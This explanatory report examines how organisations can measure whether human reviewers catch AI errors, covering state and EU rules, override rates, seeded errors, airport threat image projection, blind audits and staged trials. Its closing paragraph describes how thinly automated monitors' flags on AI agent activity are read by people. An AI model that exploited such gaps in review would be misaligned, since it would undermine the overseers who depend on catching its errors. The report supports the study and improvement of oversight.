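California requires businesses to give notice before using a covered system and to let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception to the opt-out or appeal requirement for tools that only assess whether someone can do a job or a course, provided the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate. Some of the 77 rejected applicants might therefore have no right to opt out or appeal.

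California's rules also cover fewer organisations than Colorado's. They apply to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's rules have no size limit and include nonprofits. They also cover insurance and public benefits, which California's leave out.

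### Banks, insurers and health plans

US bank supervisors focus on review of the model itself. Since 2011, their guidance on model risk has asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning that informed people who did not build a model examine it critically and can get it changed. Supervisors also expect banks to compare a model's predictions with what later happened. That comparison can show that a credit model has become unreliable, but not whether the loan officers who read its scores notice when it is wrong.

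The 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Monitaur. It would still cover a model that estimates the chance of default, but not a language model that writes the credit memo. Monitaur says the exclusion leaves banks exposed, but it sells AI governance software. A bank must still follow lending law, and Colorado's Act if the memo's recommendation influences a loan refusal.

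State insurance commissioners have developed a tool for examining how insurers use AI. Its four exhibits cover how widely a company uses AI, how it governs that use, what its high-risk systems do and what data they rely on. Monitaur described a pilot followed by a nationwide rollout in November 2026. The tool helps examiners question insurers, but a claims handler could not use it to find out what counts as an adequate review.

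Health insurance has stricter rules about who decides. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. AI tools must also consider the patient's own circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Colorado's House Bill 26-1139 also covers AI in health-insurance coverage decisions, and the National Law Review lists it as taking effect on January 1, 2027.

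The California health law focuses human review on refusals. An insurer can let software approve routine requests and save physicians' time for cases where a mistake would leave a patient without treatment. This is sensible triage, although it does not protect against approving unnecessary care. A physician's signature also does not prove that the physician reviewed the case. A physician who spends a few seconds on each refusal has not considered the patient's history, but proving that would require records of what the physician opened and for how long.

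### No catch rate required

The EU AI Act, Colorado's Act and the two California laws do not require organisations to measure their reviewers' catch rate. The EU Act comes closest, because providers must state how accurate a high-risk system is and test it against measures they have set in advance. A provider could include human reviewers in those tests and count the errors they miss, but the Act does not explicitly require this. California's health law requires insurers to review the performance and outcomes of their AI tools periodically, but does not require them to test the people who check those tools.

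An investigator could use the records in Colorado's August draft to calculate an override rate, which is how often reviewers changed a decision after a complaint. That rate doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers missed. The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. By that standard, a reviewer who reversed correct decisions would look better than one who carefully confirmed them.

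There are practical reasons not to require a catch rate from everyone. The landlord with 30 decisions a year would see about one AI error every three years, far too few to calculate a meaningful rate. Companies could also inflate their rates by choosing easy test errors or counting only the obvious ones. These objections are much weaker for a national insurer or a state benefits agency, which handles enough cases to measure a catch rate and could let an outside auditor choose the test errors.

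## How can oversight be measured in daily work?

No law described so far requires organisations to count the AI errors their reviewers miss, so those that want the figure have to build the count into their daily work. Several measures can help, but each can make review look better or worse than it is.

Suppose a clinic's doctors review 10,000 AI-drafted replies to patients every three months. The clinic wants to know how many of the AI's errors the doctors catch and whether the arrangement still saves time.

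### Overrides and review time

The clinic's software already records how often doctors change a draft. A low override rate could mean a good AI or careless doctors, so the clinic also needs the AI's error rate. If the AI errs in 5% of drafts, 500 of the 10,000 contain an error. If doctors override 1%, they change 100. Even if every change repairs an error, they catch at most 100 of the 500, or 20%. In general,

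catch rate ≤ override rate / AI error rate

If half of the overrides change correct drafts, the catch rate is at most 10%. A high override rate puts no useful limit on the catch rate, because doctors who override 6% of drafts may have caught every error or none.

The AI's error rate has to come from independent checks of drafts that no doctor has edited yet. If the checkers find 15 errors in 300 drafts, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%. With an override rate of 1%, the upper limit on the catch rate could be anywhere from 12% to 33%.

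Ghanem (2026) also recommends comparing the two rates in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security. He argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. That test is too strict for small caseloads. If an AI errs in 1% of cases, a landlord who makes 30 decisions has a 74% chance of seeing no errors. Over 500 cases, that chance is below 1%, so a record without overrides is hard to excuse.

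The clinic should count edits to substance separately from edits to wording, because some physicians in Biro's experiment edited faulty drafts but left the errors in.

Review time is most useful for spotting approvals made too quickly for a real review. A 300-word draft takes about a minute to read, so a doctor who approves it after five seconds has not read it. A longer time doesn't prove careful review, because a doctor who takes five minutes may have read the draft closely or taken a phone call. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available and watching the length of the queue. But a median can hide many rushed approvals. A doctor who spends two minutes on 60% of drafts and three seconds on the rest has a median of two minutes.

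Shorter reviews can also be sensible, since a more accurate AI needs less checking. A minimum review time would probably lead some doctors to leave drafts open while they did something else.

### A judgement recorded before the AI's answer

If doctors record their own view of a case before they see the AI's draft, the clinic can find out whether the draft changed their minds. To keep this quick, the clinic could ask one question on a sample of cases, such as whether the patient needs to be seen today.

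Suppose doctors record their own answers for 200 cases before seeing the AI's, and the two differ in 20. An independent expert later decides that the doctor's first answer was right in 8 of the 20. If the doctors kept their answer in only 3 of those 8, they gave up 5 correct judgements after seeing the AI's.

Ghanem would track how often reviewers record a judgement in advance and how often they disagree with the machine. But without the expert, the disagreement rate doesn't show who was right, and agreement may mean both made the same mistake. The procedure also changes the behaviour it measures, because doctors may look harder at the sampled cases than at the rest.

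### Seeded errors

Planting known errors gives the most direct estimate of the share of errors that doctors catch, because the clinic knows how many there were. The estimate is still imprecise with 100 planted errors. If doctors catch 70 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 79%.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| **20** | 14 | 46% to 88% |
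| **100** | 70 | 60% to 79% |
| **400** | 280 | 65% to 74% |

Detecting a change takes even more seeded errors. The clinic needs about 360 in each period for an 80% chance of noticing that the catch rate has fallen from 70% to 60%. These figures assume that each error is a separate test. If five doctors see all 100 errors, the result depends heavily on those five, and the true uncertainty is wider.

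Seeded errors may also be easier to catch than the AI's own. To check this, Ghanem proposes the coincident-failure ratio, which is the share of the AI's own errors that reviewers miss divided by the share of independently seeded errors that they miss. A ratio of 1 means that the seeded errors are a fair test, and a higher ratio means that the test overstates how well reviewers catch the AI's own errors.

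The ratio rises above 1 when the AI and the reviewer both make more mistakes on the same cases. Suppose half of the clinic's messages are easy and half are hard. On easy ones, the AI errs 1% of the time and doctors miss 20% of errors. On hard ones, the AI errs 9% of the time and doctors miss 60%. If the clinic spreads its seeded errors evenly across easy and hard messages, doctors miss 40% of them. But nine in ten of the AI's own errors are in hard messages, so doctors miss 56% of those, and the ratio is 56/40, or 1.4. A manager relying on the seeded result would expect 2% of finished replies to contain an error, but the true share is 2.8%.

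The clinic can reduce this gap by copying real errors that auditors have found, including omissions, in roughly the proportions the AI makes them. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again after every model change and rotating the test errors so that nobody learns them. He reports no data from an organisation that has done this, but airports have long used planted errors.

### Fake threats at airport security

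Airport X-ray machines can insert a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection (TIP). Schwaninger and Wales trace its basic principles to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Airports typically add fake threats to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a screener who misses a fake threat also gets a message. A screener's score is the hit rate, the share of fake threats detected.

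Airports also use TIP to keep screeners alert. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, and real bombs almost never appear. Frequent fake threats give screeners more to find and feedback they would otherwise lack. This complicates the measurement, because a hit rate recorded while fake threats are common may not hold once an airport stops inserting them.

In the largest published test, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners over four years at one European airport (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025). They estimated the reliability of the hit rate, meaning the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance and not chance. About 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the average hit rate was below 90%, because scores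 differ little when almost everyone scores higher than that.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. They found that reliability grew with the number of fake threats as a standard formula predicts. If one set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as large has reliability

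k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

A screener's score has a reliability of 0.7 after 100 fake threats. Reaching 0.8 takes about 170 fake threats in total, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. A doctor who reviews 20 drafts a day, 3% of them with a planted error, would need eight months of work to see 100 planted errors and about three years to see 390. If doctors differ from one another about as much as screeners do, a clinic can measure its staff as a group fairly quickly but should be slow to rank or punish individuals.

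Screeners with higher hit rates also did better in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But Buser and colleagues cite earlier work by Mitroff that found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

Threat image projection (TIP) is less trustworthy as a measure of how many real threats screeners catch. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) cites hit rates of roughly 80% to 90% from earlier studies and reports 88% at the airport it examined. In the study, 51 screeners judged 600 of the airport's TIP images and considered 34% unrealistic, either because the threat looked out of place or because no attacker would have put it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for fake threats placed among loose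 items in a tray but only 8% for those in bags. Since unrealistic images should be easier to spot, the hit rate probably overstates detection of real threats.

The score also leaves out false alarms, so a screener could raise it by pressing the button more often. Some systems show complete recorded images of bags, including harmless ones, which lets an airport count both missed threats and false alarms. A clinic can do the same by adding drafts it knows are correct and counting how many the doctors wrongly change.

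### How screeners and airports adapt

Screeners learn to recognise some fake threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that they could start looking for signs of fakery instead of threats. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain, and many airports let them resume screening only after they pass a test. Buser and colleagues note that some airports also attach rewards or penalties to the score, which gives screeners a stronger reason to learn what the fakes look like. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017), a two-year study of an Italian airport, found that a change involving TIP had unforeseen effects that could increase workers' resistance.

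Managers may also fail to use the results. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP results to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in fiscal year 2013. TSA blamed newer X-ray machines that could not run the software and older ones that could not upload results automatically. Local managers used the scores to decide who needed retraining, but headquarters did not analyse them for national trends. TSA did use them to maintain its image library, and might replace images that almost everyone spotted or reconsider those that almost everyone missed.

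### Planting errors where patients or claimants could be hurt

A fake bomb disappears when the test ends, but a false sentence in a patient's record can stay there. A clinic that plants errors in live work therefore needs safeguards that do not depend on the reviewer noticing:

- The software must make it impossible to send, file or pay anything that contains a seeded error. If the doctor approves the draft, the software stops it and shows the correct version for a fresh review.
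- Seeded text must stay out of the permanent record and out of any data the clinic uses to train an AI.
- The doctor must learn about the test before acting on it. A doctor who sees a planted warning of a blood clot might otherwise telephone the patient or order a scan.
- Urgent cases should be exempt, because even a short delay could do harm.
- Someone outside the review team should keep a list of every seeded error and confirm each day that none remains in the system.
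- Staff should know in advance that tests take place and what the results can be used for, though not which cases are tests.

Using closed cases or invented patients avoids most of the danger of planting errors in live work. A benefits office could add a fictitious claim to a caseworker's queue, so that a mistake would not delay anyone's rent. But staff may recognise invented cases, as when a doctor notices a patient's thin medical history. A cautious clinic could start with closed cases and plant errors in live drafts only after testing that the software blocks every planted error.

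### Auditing finished work

In a blind audit, an independent expert examines finished work without knowing whether the worker had AI or what the reviewer changed. If the sample includes unaided work, the audit also measures the excess escaped errors from Lijo's calculation. Seeded errors can't provide that figure because they don't show how many mistakes people make when they write without AI.

Errors can remain even when an audit finds none. If 1% of finished replies contain an error, an audit of 300 will find nothing about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean audit of 300 is therefore consistent with a true error rate of about 1%, or 100 wrong replies in the clinic's 10,000. Dividing 3 by the number of replies audited gives roughly this upper limit when no errors are found, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes a clean audit of about 3,000 replies.

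The way a clinic samples cases for audit also affects its estimated error rate. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 cases and handles 9,000 on its own, and auditors check 200 of each. They find errors in 20 flagged cases (10%) and 2 unflagged ones (1%). Pooling the samples gives an error rate of 5.5%, which is too high because flagged cases are half the sample but only a tenth of the work. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all cases gives 1.9%.

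Auditors also miss errors. If two auditors check the same cases separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many they missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 18, and 12 appear on both lists. The second auditor found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%, so the second list of 18 probably contains about 60% of all the errors, which puts the total at about 30. Together the auditors found 26, leaving about four that both missed. This estimate assumes that the auditors miss errors independently of each other. If both tend to miss the same difficult errors, the true total is higher. To find omissions, auditors also need the patient's message and record.

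Blinding can also fail if an auditor recognises an AI's style, and the auditor may then judge those replies more harshly or more kindly. Asking auditors to guess which replies involved AI would show whether the blinding worked.

### Later outcomes and tests without AI

Later outcomes for patients or claimants are the closest measure of harm. Screening programmes use interval cancers, and a benefits agency can count decisions reversed on appeal. These outcomes take time to appear and have many causes, and for some decisions they are never known. A doctor who judges a thyroid lump harmless may not order a biopsy, so nobody learns whether the judgement was right. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) includes this problem, known as partial verification, among the biases it checks for in studies of thyroid AI. An organisation can reduce it by following up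 a random sample of cases, regardless of the original decision. Appeal counts need the same correction because many people never challenge a wrong decision.

Tests without AI show whether reviewers still have the skill to do the work. Ghanem suggests using them at regular intervals to measure what share of deliberately planted errors reviewers catch. The first test should take place before reviewers start using the AI.

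People who do a task well alone don't always review an AI's work well. In the knee-scan experiment, when the AI was wrong, clinicians read the scans more accurately if they hadn't seen its answer. A hospital that tested them only without AI would have overestimated how well they could correct the AI's errors. People may also concentrate harder during a test than in ordinary work.

### When the figures do not fit together

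Using several measures helps because their results can conflict. Suppose the clinic reports that its AI makes errors in 5% of drafts, that doctors override 1% of drafts, that they catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, and that an audit of 300 finished replies found nothing wrong. These figures can't all be accurate, even though each one except the override rate looks reassuring or ordinary.

Doctors override 1% of the AI's replies, so they correct at most a fifth of its errors, and at least 4% of finished replies should still be wrong. An audit of 300 replies should have found about 12 wrong ones. Doctors miss at least 80% of the AI's own errors but only 30% of the seeded ones, so the coincident-failure ratio is at least 2.7. Perhaps the seeded errors are too obvious, or perhaps the people who checked the raw drafts counted small flaws that the later auditors ignored. The clinic can find out by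 having the same auditors apply the same standard to the same replies before and after editing.

A doctor working through an inbox can't see this pattern. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results over days or weeks and can have the AI or the work redesigned. The person who receives these figures needs the authority to carry out systemic oversight.

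### Counting all the work

Time needs to be measured as well as errors. Lijo's calculation counts the time saved (τ) only until the worker hands over the result, so it omits later work by other people. Li and Wang recommend comparing the existing clinical pathway with and without AI, including the decisions that follow. A tool that speeds up scan reading but leads to more biopsies may save a radiologist time while adding to a surgeon's workload.

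If the clinic's doctors took four minutes to write a reply unaided and three minutes with AI, including checking and correction, AI would save 25% of their time on replies, or 10,000 minutes over 10,000 replies.

| | Minutes |
|---|---|
| **Saved by doctors on 10,000 replies** | 10,000 |
| **Reviewing 100 seeded drafts** | −300 |
| **Auditing 300 finished replies at 10 minutes each** | −3,000 |
| **Nurses answering 500 extra follow-up messages at 6 minutes each** | −3,000 |
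| **Net saving** | 3,700 |

The net saving is about 9% after auditing, which takes nearly a third of the original gain. The time spent auditing depends on how many replies the clinic audits, not how many it sends, so a larger clinic that audited the same number would lose a smaller share. The clinic should also record how many messages doctors pass to colleagues, because a doctor can look fast by passing on the difficult ones.

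### A trial that continues after the novelty wears off

The clinic needs a comparison to tell from these figures what the AI changed, and a staged trial can provide one. The clinic first measures doctors' time and errors while they work without AI. During this stage, the software records drafts that nobody sees, so the clinic can measure the AI's error rate without risk to patients. The clinic then randomly assigns doctors to work with or without the AI, and auditors check both groups' work without knowing which doctors used the AI.

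The trial also has to last, because people change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with repeated use. They propose assigning some people to have the tool throughout, some never to have it, some to start at different dates and some to stop at different dates. In an invented example, the four groups might look like this after six months:

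| Experience with the AI | Finished cases with an error |
|---|---|
| **Never had it** | 4% |
| **Using it for the first time** | 2% |
| **Used it for six months** | 5% |
| **Used it for six months, then lost it** | 6% |

The AI initially cuts the error rate by two percentage points. Habituation, the change that comes with use, then raises it by three, leaving it one point higher than without AI. People who have just lost the tool have an error rate two points higher than people who never had it, which suggests a loss of skill. A one-week trial would have shown the AI halving the error rate.

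Many trials switch the AI on and off from case to case. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the results if using the tool changes how people work without it, because the unaided cases then no longer show how people would work if they had never used it. The Polish colonoscopy researchers suspected the same bias in some trials in their field. Staggering the dates when people start using the AI avoids this bias but splits them into more groups, which makes each estimate less precise.

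Wang and Baiocchi developed the design for tools that recommend a single decision, though they say the same concepts apply to language models. The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. If a vendor updated the software halfway through, the clinic could not separate the effect of experience from the effect of the update. The clinic should keep the same version throughout or treat an update as a new start. The design also assumes that one person's access does not affect another's decisions. Where colleagues discuss cases and share tips, assigning whole teams is safer than assigning individuals.

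Such trials need large audits. Auditors have to check about 1,140 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 4% to 2%, and about 6,700 in each group for the same chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5%. They need even more if some doctors are consistently better than others, because cases from the same doctor are not independent. Small clinics would have to run a trial together.

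The clinic should write its stopping rule before the trial starts, when nobody has results to defend. It might pause the AI if audited errors exceed the comparison group's by more than a set margin, if a seeded error reaches a patient, or if a reply causes serious harm. Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. With five equally spaced checks at the usual 5% significance level, that chance is about 14%. Using a threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings it back to 5%. For patient safety, a clinic may reasonably accept more false alarms, since a missed problem may do much more harm than the time lost to an unnecessary pause.

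### Which sectors publish results

Few organisations that use AI publish enough to show both what their reviewers catch and what they miss.

| Sector | What outsiders can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Airport security** | Research on hit rates at some European airports | US target scores and results |
| **Breast screening** | Cancer detection and interval cancers in trials | Catch rates for the AI's own errors |
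| **US food assistance** | Payment error rates | How many errors reviewers caught or missed |
| **Courts** | Decisions about invented citations | Errors nobody noticed, and the number of filings prepared with AI |
| **AI companies** | Some figures on how much AI work people review | How many errors escape that review |

None of the studies described earlier from banking, insurance or hospitals that use AI to draft text uses catch rates that organisations routinely publish.

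Airports measure detection more systematically, but governments have a reason to keep the results secret, since attackers could use them. GAO withheld TSA's TIP scores because they were both sensitive and unreliable. GAO also reported that TSA itself judged the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable, so publishing them might have misled the public.

AI companies use AI agents in their own research and decide for themselves whether to publish figures on how that work is reviewed, and how to define them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). At Anthropic, the developer of Claude, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50. These numbers show how little people read, but not how many problems they miss. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues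 (2026) note that there is little data on how often AI-introduced errors escape human review. They recommend that companies assess in retrospect how well oversight worked, but rank this among their most laborious proposals. They also suggest that companies could share sensitive results only with outside auditors or government officials. Hospitals and banks that fear lawsuits or bad publicity could likewise report confidentially to a regulator what share of errors their reviewers catch.
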